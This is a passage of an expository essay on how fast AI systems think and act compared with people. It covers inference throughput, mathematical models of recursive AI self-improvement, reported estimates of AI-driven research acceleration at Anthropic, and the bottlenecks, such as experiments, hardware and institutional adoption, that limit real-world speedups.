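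Customers can also pay for speed without switching to a weaker model. Willison reported that in February Anthropic began charging six times the normal price to run Claude Opus 4.6 about 2.5 times faster, with a 50% discount for the first few days.

### Latency, serial speed and throughput

"Fast" can refer to latency, serial speed, or throughput. Latency is the delay before a system answers. Serial speed is how many steps it can take in a given time when each step needs the result of the last. Throughput is how much total work it does in a given time, including work done in parallel.

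Suppose that an insurance company uses a language model to decide whether to pay claims, and that the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each one. At a serial speed of 80 tokens per second, the latency is 25 seconds. At 1,000 tokens per second, it is 2 seconds. (Reading the claim and sending the answer back add a little to both.)

If the company runs a thousand copies of the slower model, its throughput rises to 80,000 tokens, or 40 decisions, per second. In an hour it can settle 144,000 claims, which would keep a large staff busy for months. But each customer still waits 25 seconds for a decision, the same as with one copy.

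More copies reduce the delay only if they can split the work of a single decision. If half of the 2,000 tokens must be generated one after another and the copies can share the rest, adding copies brings the delay closer to 12.5 seconds but never below it. Having every copy attempt the whole problem may improve the answer, but it won't produce one sooner unless some attempts finish early.

Companies that run models for many customers have to trade the speed of each answer against the total output of their chips. A chip spends much of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, and it can use the weights it fetches for many customers at once. Serving more customers together therefore increases the chip's total output, but beyond a certain point it slows each customer's answer.

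Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that one rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips could produce about 400,000 tokens per second in total from a large open model. It assumes each user expects at least 35 tokens per second. At that speed, the rack could serve more than 11,000 people at once.

Epoch AI also found a fixed delay of about 5 milliseconds per step, no matter how few people are using the rack. If each step produced one token, that delay alone would limit any single user to 200 tokens per second. Speculative decoding can get around this limit by using a small, fast model to guess several tokens ahead and the large model to check all the guesses in one step. Correct guesses reduce the number of steps the large model needs.

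Erdil recommended comparing people and machines by throughput, and on that measure machines are improving very quickly. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run models of a given size to grow 3.4-fold per year. Ordinary serial speed seems to have changed much less. In October 2025 a coding company advertised a model that ran at 950 tokens per second, 13 times faster than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which implies about 73 for Sonnet. Ten months later, DeepSeek's model was hardly faster than Sonnet had been. This comparison across companies is rough, but it suggests that AI companies have mostly used better hardware to serve more people and run larger models.

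### How much faster models could become

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that current delays are far from any physical limit. He starts from a 2025 demonstration in which a model on Cerebras hardware produced 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. He lists ten ways to reduce the delay. Some shorten the work, for example by designing a programming language that needs fewer tokens or by cutting waste from the model's reasoning. Others speed up each step through fewer layers, faster clocks, better cooling or a chip with the model wired into it.

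If engineers combined all of these, Branwen would not be surprised to see the task finished in about 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster than in the demonstration. This is an informed guess, and the speedups may not fully multiply. Taalas has since tried one of his suggestions, a chip dedicated to a single model. The chip produces 17,000 tokens per second, about 11 times the speed in his example, but its model is about nine times smaller, which probably accounts for much of the gain. Branwen doubts that anyone would often need a complicated program within milliseconds.

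An AI chip engineer proposed a more extreme design in the discussion under Erdil's post. If every connection in a model had its own multiplier circuit, the model could run a million or more times faster than the brain. For a model with 175 billion connections, this design would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100.

Another participant replied that signals cannot travel faster than light. A single chip large enough for a brain-sized model would cover about two square kilometres, so its clock could tick only about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that nobody would build it as one chip, and that thousands of small chips could each run a fast clock. But signals between the chips would still take time, and each layer of the model would have to wait for the one before. The engineer also said that companies won't build such a machine because they earn more from the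 same silicon if many users share it.

### Where machines are faster, and where people are

Machines have by far their largest speed advantage over people in arithmetic. One commenter in the same discussion estimated that machines multiply two ten-digit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, but write only about twenty times faster, at 50 tokens per second.

Machines have a greater speed advantage in reading than in writing, because a model can process all the words of a document in parallel. Epoch AI calculates that a whole rack working for one user needs about a millisecond of computation to read 8,000 tokens. That is about 6,000 words, which the average person reads in 25 minutes. Even if other delays raised the total to one second, the model would be 1,500 times faster.

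A machine doesn't need a language model for simple reactions. Branwen points out that a virtual-reality headset responds to its wearer's movements every 10 milliseconds. He also mentions a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors because a high-speed camera shows it what its opponent is about to throw. According to Zheng and Meister, StarCraft tournaments admit programs only if their owners slow them to a human rate of action. Trading firms compete over much shorter times than these.

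| Task | Person | Machine | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a signal by a fixed rule | 213 ms | about 10 ms | Machine, about 20 times |
| Reading 6,000 words | 25 minutes | 1 s, allowing for delays | Machine, about 1,500 times |
| Writing | 2 words per second | 59 to 900 words per second | Machine, about 30 to 450 times |
| Reacting to a signal after 2,000 tokens of reasoning | 213 ms, without reasoning | 2 to 25 s | Person, about 10 to 120 times |

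For decisions that need thought, no single ratio describes how much faster a model is than a person. A model running at 80 tokens per second produces 2,000 tokens of reasoning in 25 seconds, about 30 times faster than a person, who would need over twelve minutes to type them. But people do not spell out their thoughts at that length, and an expert may see the answer at a glance. A model may also need many more than 2,000 tokens to reach an expert's standard. Chess programs were at this stage in 1997, when a program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only with orders of magnitude more time to think.

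People still react faster than a machine that has to reason in words before it acts. In the 213 milliseconds that a person needs to press a button, a model running at 80 tokens per second produces 17 tokens, about one short sentence. A driver travelling at 30 metres per second who takes one second to react to a child running into the road covers 30 metres before braking. If a model reasoned for 2,000 tokens first, the car would cover 750 metres at 80 tokens per second, or 60 metres at 1,000 tokens per second. The Taalas chip could finish reasoning before the car had travelled 4 metres, but with the judgement of a small model from 2024. A simple controller that doesn't reason in words would be a better choice for the brakes.

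## Machines that speed up their own improvement

If machines think faster than people, they can also do research faster, including the research that makes machines faster. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of machine learning, noted in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) that the cost of computing halved about every four years through the work of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that if an equally large community of artificial scientists joined them, the next halving would take only two years. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would bring the cost down faster still.

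Eliezer Yudkowsky later reduced the argument to a series. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are programs running on the latest computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' research in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three, and so on. The total time in years is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

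so they would complete infinitely many doublings within four years. This is the speed explosion in its simplest form, because the researchers never become more intelligent, only faster.

Solomonoff's own calculation included money. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1, and

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

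where R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists. The number 0.173 makes x double every four years if the community stays the same size. If R is 1, the yearly budget would buy a second community as large as the original one at the starting price, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. A tenth of that budget delays the date to about 11 years, and a hundredth to about 21 and a half. Solomonoff did not expect infinitely many scientists. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped applying, and he settled for at least a hundredfold expansion over the 11 years.

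### A floor under the loop

Yudkowsky's series works only if each doubling can take less time than the one before. But engineers have to build and install each new computer. If that always takes at least a month, the first five doublings still take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 = 46.5 months, but the sixth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later doubling also takes a month. Speed then doubles twelve times a year, increasing by a factor of 4,096 annually, but it never reaches infinity.

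| Shortest possible turn | Speed after four years | Time until speed has grown a million-fold |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Infinite | Just under 4 years |
| One month | 64 times the original | 5 years and 6 weeks |
| One year | 8 times the original | 21 years |

The minimum length of each round of improvement matters much more than whether the speed ever becomes infinite. A one-month minimum delays the million-fold speed-up by little more than a year, while a one-year minimum delays it by 17 years.

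### When growth reaches infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord has worked out which feedback loops can reach infinity and which cannot. As Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains, most recent models start from the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of the machines' capability, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly present capability feeds further progress.

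If r is 0, capability has no effect on progress, and A grows linearly. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity on a definite date. When r is 2, the doubling time halves with every doubling, as in Yudkowsky's series. When r is 1.1, the doubling time shrinks by about 7 percent each time, so a series that began with a two-year doubling would take about 30 years to reach infinity.

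Ord then asked what happens if progress depends on capability in some other way, so that dA/dt = f(A) for any function f. The time needed for each small gain dA is dA/f(A). Adding up these times all the way to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting capability A₀ to ∞

A reaches infinity at time t* if this sum is finite, and never does otherwise. With f(A) = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite, because the sum has no limit. Even Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than growth that reaches infinity. In continuous models like these, however, only a narrow range of functions f makes A grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity.

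### Progress in steps

Improvements in AI take time to feed back into research, although a differential equation treats the feedback as immediate. Ord's example is the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, each increase in volume would take about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume would rise in steps. In AI research the steps can last months or years, because a company has to finish a new model before that model can help build the next.

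The result changes if improvement happens in discrete steps instead of continuously. With f(A) = A², a starting value of A = 1, and time measured so that k is 1, A reaches infinity at time 1 in the continuous version. If each step instead adds A² to A, the first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. They grow very fast, but A is still finite after any finite number of steps.

Everything therefore depends on how many steps fit into a given period. Ord calls the time that one turn of the loop takes the generation time, a term he borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. If Tₙ is the generation time of turn n, his theorem states that A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

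1. the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
2. A eventually passes every finite level.

Ord named the condition on generation times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose runner must cover infinitely many, ever shorter distances. A loop with any fixed minimum generation time cannot meet this condition. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached the same result in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* for a model in which ideas arrive at random moments. A fixed delay before each idea takes effect is enough to keep that model from reaching infinity in a finite time.

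The theorem does not measure danger, as Ord's examples illustrate once the turns are given lengths. Suppose that turn n takes 1/n years, so the turns last 12 months, 6 months, 4, 3 and so on. The generation time falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total time eventually passes any limit (it reaches ten years on turn 12,367). A therefore never becomes infinite, no matter how much each turn adds. Yet if A starts at 1 and each turn multiplies it by 2 to the power A, it is 2 after the first turn, 8 after the second, 2,048 after the third, and a number with 620 digits after the fourth, at 25 months.

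Now suppose that turn n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. The turns shorten slightly faster than before, so their total length is finite and A reaches infinity. But this takes about a hundred years, and at the end of the 99th year A is still only a little over 400. This loop would be safer to live through than the previous one, even though it ends in infinity.

Ord thinks there is almost certainly a minimum time between one generation and the next. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and designing better training for a model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson have considered models that keep shortening the training of their successors, and Ord expects that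 training time to reach a minimum too.

This is why, among explosive outcomes, he considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote. Such growth follows whenever each turn's gain grows more than in proportion to A and the generation time cannot fall to zero. He allows that the outcome may not be explosive, since AI research by AI might only speed progress up by a fixed multiple or might fizzle out.

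Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through several phases. It starts as an exponential at the pace of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and growth is faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as capability approaches some limit. Ord does not think any of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

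### Ideas that get harder to find

A loop can also fail because each turn achieves less than the one before. Toby Walsh objected that if each generation of a machine improves by half as much as the previous one, it can go on improving forever without doubling its original intelligence. In Ord's terms, A stays below a finite limit even after infinitely many turns.

Diminishing returns are central to the philosopher David Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis. He argues that improvements to intelligence should get harder to find, as discoveries do elsewhere, and that exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady gains at tasks such as chess. Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten. A steady rise in rating therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and it is unclear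 whether the progress should be described as linear or exponential.

There is better evidence that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a regular pace because the industry kept adding researchers. Solomonoff assumed a fixed amount of research per doubling, so the doublings in his series come too soon if each one needs more research than the last.

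A standard equation from the economics of growth takes account of this:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is usually at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as A rises. If L stays constant, A then cannot sustain even exponential growth.

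If AI instead does the research and A measures how efficiently it runs, each doubling of A lets a company run twice as many artificial researchers on the same chips. The extra labour raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which lowers it by a factor of 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. Ord points out that this is strictly an explosion of labour, since the artificial researchers become more numerous but no better at thinking.

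*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to measure this balance. Its 22 authors include Davidson, Eth and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. They call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. They also write it as r, but it is not the same as the exponent in Ord's equation, which equals 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ is greater than β. An analysis of past progress in three subfields of AI put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.9. If it stayed in that range after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

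The estimate depends on a good deal of modelling. According to Li and colleagues, Chan's group used central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which growth economists normally rule out for people. Solomonoff suggested that machines might differ because people share ideas through slow speech and writing, whereas each part of a large machine could quickly access all the information in the others. He therefore expected the machine's scientific output to grow much faster than its size, a prediction that past data on human researchers cannot test.

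When Li and colleagues put the two values into the continuous equation, with software efficiency initially doubling every four and a half months, efficiency reached infinity after about 17 months. They offer the figure as an illustration, not a forecast. The pace of improvement rises tenfold in the first 15 months, then from tenfold to infinite in the last seven weeks. By then one training run would take longer than the time left, so the equation is least believable in those final weeks, when it predicts the most acceleration.

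### Computing power and other bottlenecks

AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which need computing power. If software improves a hundredfold while the number of chips stays the same, a company has a hundred times as many artificial researchers competing for the same chips. A bakery with one oven similarly gains little from a tenth baker. Economists call inputs like bakers and ovens complements, and inputs that can replace each other, such as gas and electric ovens, substitutes.

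In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, or σ. They used data on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes; if it is below 1, they are complements, and the supply of computing power limits research effort no matter how many researchers there are. In that second case, an intelligence explosion would require each discovery to make the next one so much easier that even a fixed human staff would have set it off, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

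Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ depends on whether they count raw computing power or experiments near the scale of the largest models. Computing power became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used much more of it per employee, so it looked like a substitute for employees, with σ at 2.58. But the largest models also grew, and the cost of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead, σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

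Twenty-seven observations are too few to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research. They took a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, which said research used a third as much computing power as training, and applied it to every company and year. They warn that this could make the estimate based on large experiments badly wrong.

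Those who expect an explosion reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments, and that small experiments can often predict what will work in a large model. Under Whitfill and Wu's equations, researchers who can always learn from experiments a thousandth of full size gain a one-off factor of a thousand, but the ceiling still holds as models grow. The artificial researchers would escape it only if they kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. Chan and colleagues consider this plausible but call the evidence on computing power mixed.

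Tasks that AI cannot do are another possible bottleneck. Better technology might let AI do its present tasks more cheaply, or it might reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes these two effects. The tasks in its model are complements, so cheap AI labour on some cannot fully make up for slow human work on the rest. The model leaves out limits on computing power. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson and others in which an explosion happens even though some tasks still need people, if automation advances fast enough, but nobody has good data on which tasks AI will remain unable to do.

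Training also takes time, and can last three months or more for a leading model. If every turn of the loop needed a new three-month run, and each run doubled the researchers' speed, their speed would rise at most 16-fold a year. Companies can avoid the wait by training an existing model further, or shorten it with more efficient methods. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Factories and chip plants take even longer, so the recent debate has moved from Solomonoff's loop, which ran through hardware, to one that runs through software alone.

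### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI systems already do much of the work in the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent. These figures measure activity, and a company can produce far more code without improving its models any faster.

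METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the effect on progress. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their conclusions in November. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR worked entirely from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

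The main public evidence is an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from every developer lowers it to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

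METR's best estimate is a factor of two, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3. It also guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. Epoch AI found that several public measures of AI capability had sped up earlier, apparently when models that reason at length before answering arrived in 2024. A new method can therefore accelerate progress without a feedback loop. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same gain.

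Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of how fast the algorithms are improving and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

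If the pace of progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, estimates how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better models come from more training compute and better software. METR is confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up, so software must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Better software in turn comes from research labour and experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, and labour must have grown by a factor of four to nine. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra puts the necessary increase today at perhaps tenfold, though she calls the figure very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own gain at about twelvefold.

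Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but a company whose researchers get more done has good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments too. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45

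By this formula, doubling progress takes three and a half times as much labour if computing power stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. He concludes that AI's labour explains less than half of the acceleration. His argument also bears on the dispute about bottlenecks, because if a company must keep buying chips to keep its artificial researchers useful, its self-improvement loop does not run on software alone.

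A controlled trial avoids some of these problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model. METR randomly assigned some of them to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and the rest to use the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task with an easily timed result, but the two models went on sale within months of each other.

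Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research changed between August and November. According to Brinsa, the company said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace, while a private version of the same report said it was plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

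The third premise therefore has support in a weak form, since AI is already speeding up the research that improves AI. But the speed explosion requires each round of improvement to shorten the next, and a single doubling of the pace cannot establish that. Even a steadily rising growth rate would not show that growth is approaching infinity. In Ord's example, an index grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If this pattern continued forever, the index would outgrow every exponential but still be finite on every date. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably close to it.

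Ord would look at the generation time. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report how long each round of training takes. METR's public report gives no separate figures for the stages of training.

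## What fast thinking has to wait for

The fourth premise of the speed argument is that events in the world will move at machine speed. But a machine speeds up only the steps of a task that it does itself, and most tasks also involve waiting for something, such as a delivery or a laboratory result. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the steps that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole task can be done. He was writing about computers with many processors, but the same arithmetic applies to any task.

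### Amdahl's law

Let p be the share of a task's time that goes on thinking, and s the factor by which the thinking speeds up. If everything else takes as long as before, then

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for parts. A machine that thinks 100 times faster would finish the thinking in 0.9 days but still wait 10 days for the parts, so the project would take 10.9 days, about 9 times faster than before. A machine that thinks a million times faster would take 10 days and about 8 seconds. However fast the machine thinks, the project can't go more than 10 times faster.

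| Share of the task that is thinking | Speedup if thinking is 100 times faster | Speedup if thinking is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 91 | 1,000 |

Once the thinking is fast, shortening the waits saves far more time than speeding up the thinking again. In the 100-day project, increasing the thinking speedup from 100 times to a million times saves less than a day, but getting the parts in five days instead of ten saves five days.

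*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to chip design. If engineers spend a fifth of a project writing the design, an AI system that writes it 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by only 23.5 percent. The one-fifth share is illustrative rather than measured, and it would change if AI also sped up the testing. Engineers can also save time by testing one part of a design while the AI system is still writing another.

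Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, mentions Gustafson's law as a counterpoint: people with faster tools often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. While one project waits ten days for parts, a fast machine could plan thousands of others. Each would still take at least ten days, but they could all finish at about the same time.

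### Experiments and trials

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued against the singularity by pointing to the time that scientific work takes. *Thinkism* (2008) quotes a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how proteins fold within hours and e-mails orders to laboratories. Two days later, a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly objected that thinking alone does not produce knowledge. Nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything published about them, because scientists have not yet collected most of the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and greater intelligence would not make cells grow faster.

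One step of that scenario has since largely come true. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which has saved scientists a great many experiments. But to learn how, it needed protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

*When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an experiment that gives Kelly some support. Researchers ran up to 2,000 rounds of a program that generates scientific hypotheses by linking concepts. After a few hundred rounds, it was still adding and connecting concepts, but the new ones no longer took it any further from where it had started. DeBardeleben suggests that at some point a real test may be worth more than another round of thinking. The experiment used only one system, and a better one might go on much longer before it stalled.

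In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025), Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues estimated how much AI could speed up biomedical research as scientists now do it. They concluded that future systems might make the thinking up to 100 times faster and the laboratory work up to 25 times faster. They drew on published cases, many reported by the developers of the AI systems involved.

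| Task | Usual time | With AI or robots | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
| A study done entirely on computers | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 |
| Making 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| A protein engineering project | 6–12 months | 6 months | 1–2 |
| 688 chemistry experiments | about 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |

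The protein project took six months, partly because of shipping delays. Its researchers thought better planning could have cut that to two months, and continuous operation to a week or two, so most of the delay had little to do with biology. The chemistry robot ran 16 samples at a time, day and night. If it kept all 16 places full, each experiment took about four and a half hours, close to the half day a chemist needs. The robot therefore produced results 40 times faster, but the wait for each result was not much shorter.

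Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments. They found large speedups in writing and publishing more plausible.

Clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs work only slightly better than the old ones. To detect an effect half as large, a trial needs about four times as many patients. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the average cancer drug extends life by a few months, so researchers have to run a huge trial to be sure that it works. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough. If AI found drugs with much larger effects, trials could be smaller and shorter, but researchers would still have to wait five years to learn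 whether a drug is safe over that period.

### Slow machinery and missing information

Speed causes difficulties even for a machine that only has to watch and react. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) describes the world as dim and noisy to fast sensors. If 10,000 particles of light reach one pixel of a camera every second, a camera taking 100 pictures per second catches about 100 of them in each picture. That number varies by chance by about 10 percent, which is good enough for most purposes. At 10,000 pictures per second, the pixel catches an average of one particle per picture, and in more than a third of the pictures it catches none. Unless the light is brighter, the faster camera has to combine many pictures to show anything clearly.

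Sandberg also describes the world as sluggish for fast controllers. A signal travelling at speed v takes 2L/v seconds to reach the far end of a machine of length L and return. Large machines also take longer to move, so he adds a delay of K seconds for each metre of length. A processor that ticks f times per second therefore counts

(2/v + K) × L × f

ticks before it receives a response. (The published formula divides by f, which must be a slip, since a faster clock fits more ticks into the same delay.) For a robot arm one metre long that takes a tenth of a second to respond, a processor with a billion ticks per second waits about ten ticks for the signal and 100 million for the arm.

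Today's language models are slow enough that this seldom matters. An ordinary model produces about eight tokens in a tenth of a second. The Taalas chip would produce 1,700, enough to reconsider the movement before the arm had finished it. Extra speed can help even when a machine is already fast enough to act in time. Electronic controllers could trigger an airbag in time by the early 1970s, and Sandberg notes that faster ones have mostly allowed a more sophisticated decision.

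Other decisions have to wait for evidence. A factory might make 100 parts an hour, with one in a hundred normally faulty. If two of the first hundred are faulty, the fault rate may have doubled, but luck alone produces two or more faults about a quarter of the time. Twenty faults in the first thousand would be much stronger evidence, since luck produces that many only about once in 300 times. Those thousand parts take ten hours to make, however fast a computer inspects them. Stopping the production line sooner would mean a greater risk of a false alarm.

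Sandberg concludes that the real limit on the speed of a decision may be how much uncertainty people will accept. In October 2013 the price of oil jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur War, fought 40 years earlier. A trader who stopped to check the date would have realized that the tweet was about the past, but would have acted too late.

### How much intelligence can achieve

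Amodei treats intelligence as a complement to other inputs, so a laboratory that has run out of data may gain little from more intelligence. He lists five things that could limit what extra intelligence achieves and suggests ways around some of them. He rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

| Limit | Amodei's example | Possible way around it |
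|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on animals take months | Learn the same thing from cells in a dish |
| Need for data | Physicists cannot choose between theories | Build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead | None given |
| Constraints from people | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or the science behind it |
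| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

He expects intelligence to run into these limits at first and to find ways around many of them over time. He guesses that powerful AI could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times more frequent, so that the next 50 to 100 years of progress would take five to ten. His best evidence is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The slowness of cells does not easily explain that delay, which counts against Kelly's view that thinking may be only a small part of science.

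Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, yet he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten, which would be at least as fast. These views are consistent if experiments have a fixed minimum length. Each round of experiments needs the results of the last, so only a few rounds fit into one year. Ten years leaves time for many rounds, and AI could run thousands of independent experiments in each.

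A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of the essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that anyone could be confident that most of these limits are unavoidable. One case collected by Hebenstreit and colleagues supports this doubt, because a wait that seemed to be part of the physics depended on the method. Sintering, which means heating a powder until it fuses, had taken between two and six hours, and an automated materials laboratory reduced this to ten minutes.

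Simulation can also replace many experiments. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that survives extreme conditions. AI agents propose ten thousand candidates, simulations reduce them to forty, and the laboratory chooses six to make. The instrument that has to test them has room in its schedule for only two. The simulations have saved a great deal of laboratory work, but the project still has to wait for the instrument. The simulations also depend on earlier measurements. Kelly pointed out that scientists can test a simulated cell only at the speed of a real one.

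### How organisations adopt AI

Many of the waits in Amodei's table come from nature, but organisations are slow too. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), argues that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the technology improves very quickly. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and people then have to change how they work to use them.

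Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners who only replaced their steam engines gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same delay with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

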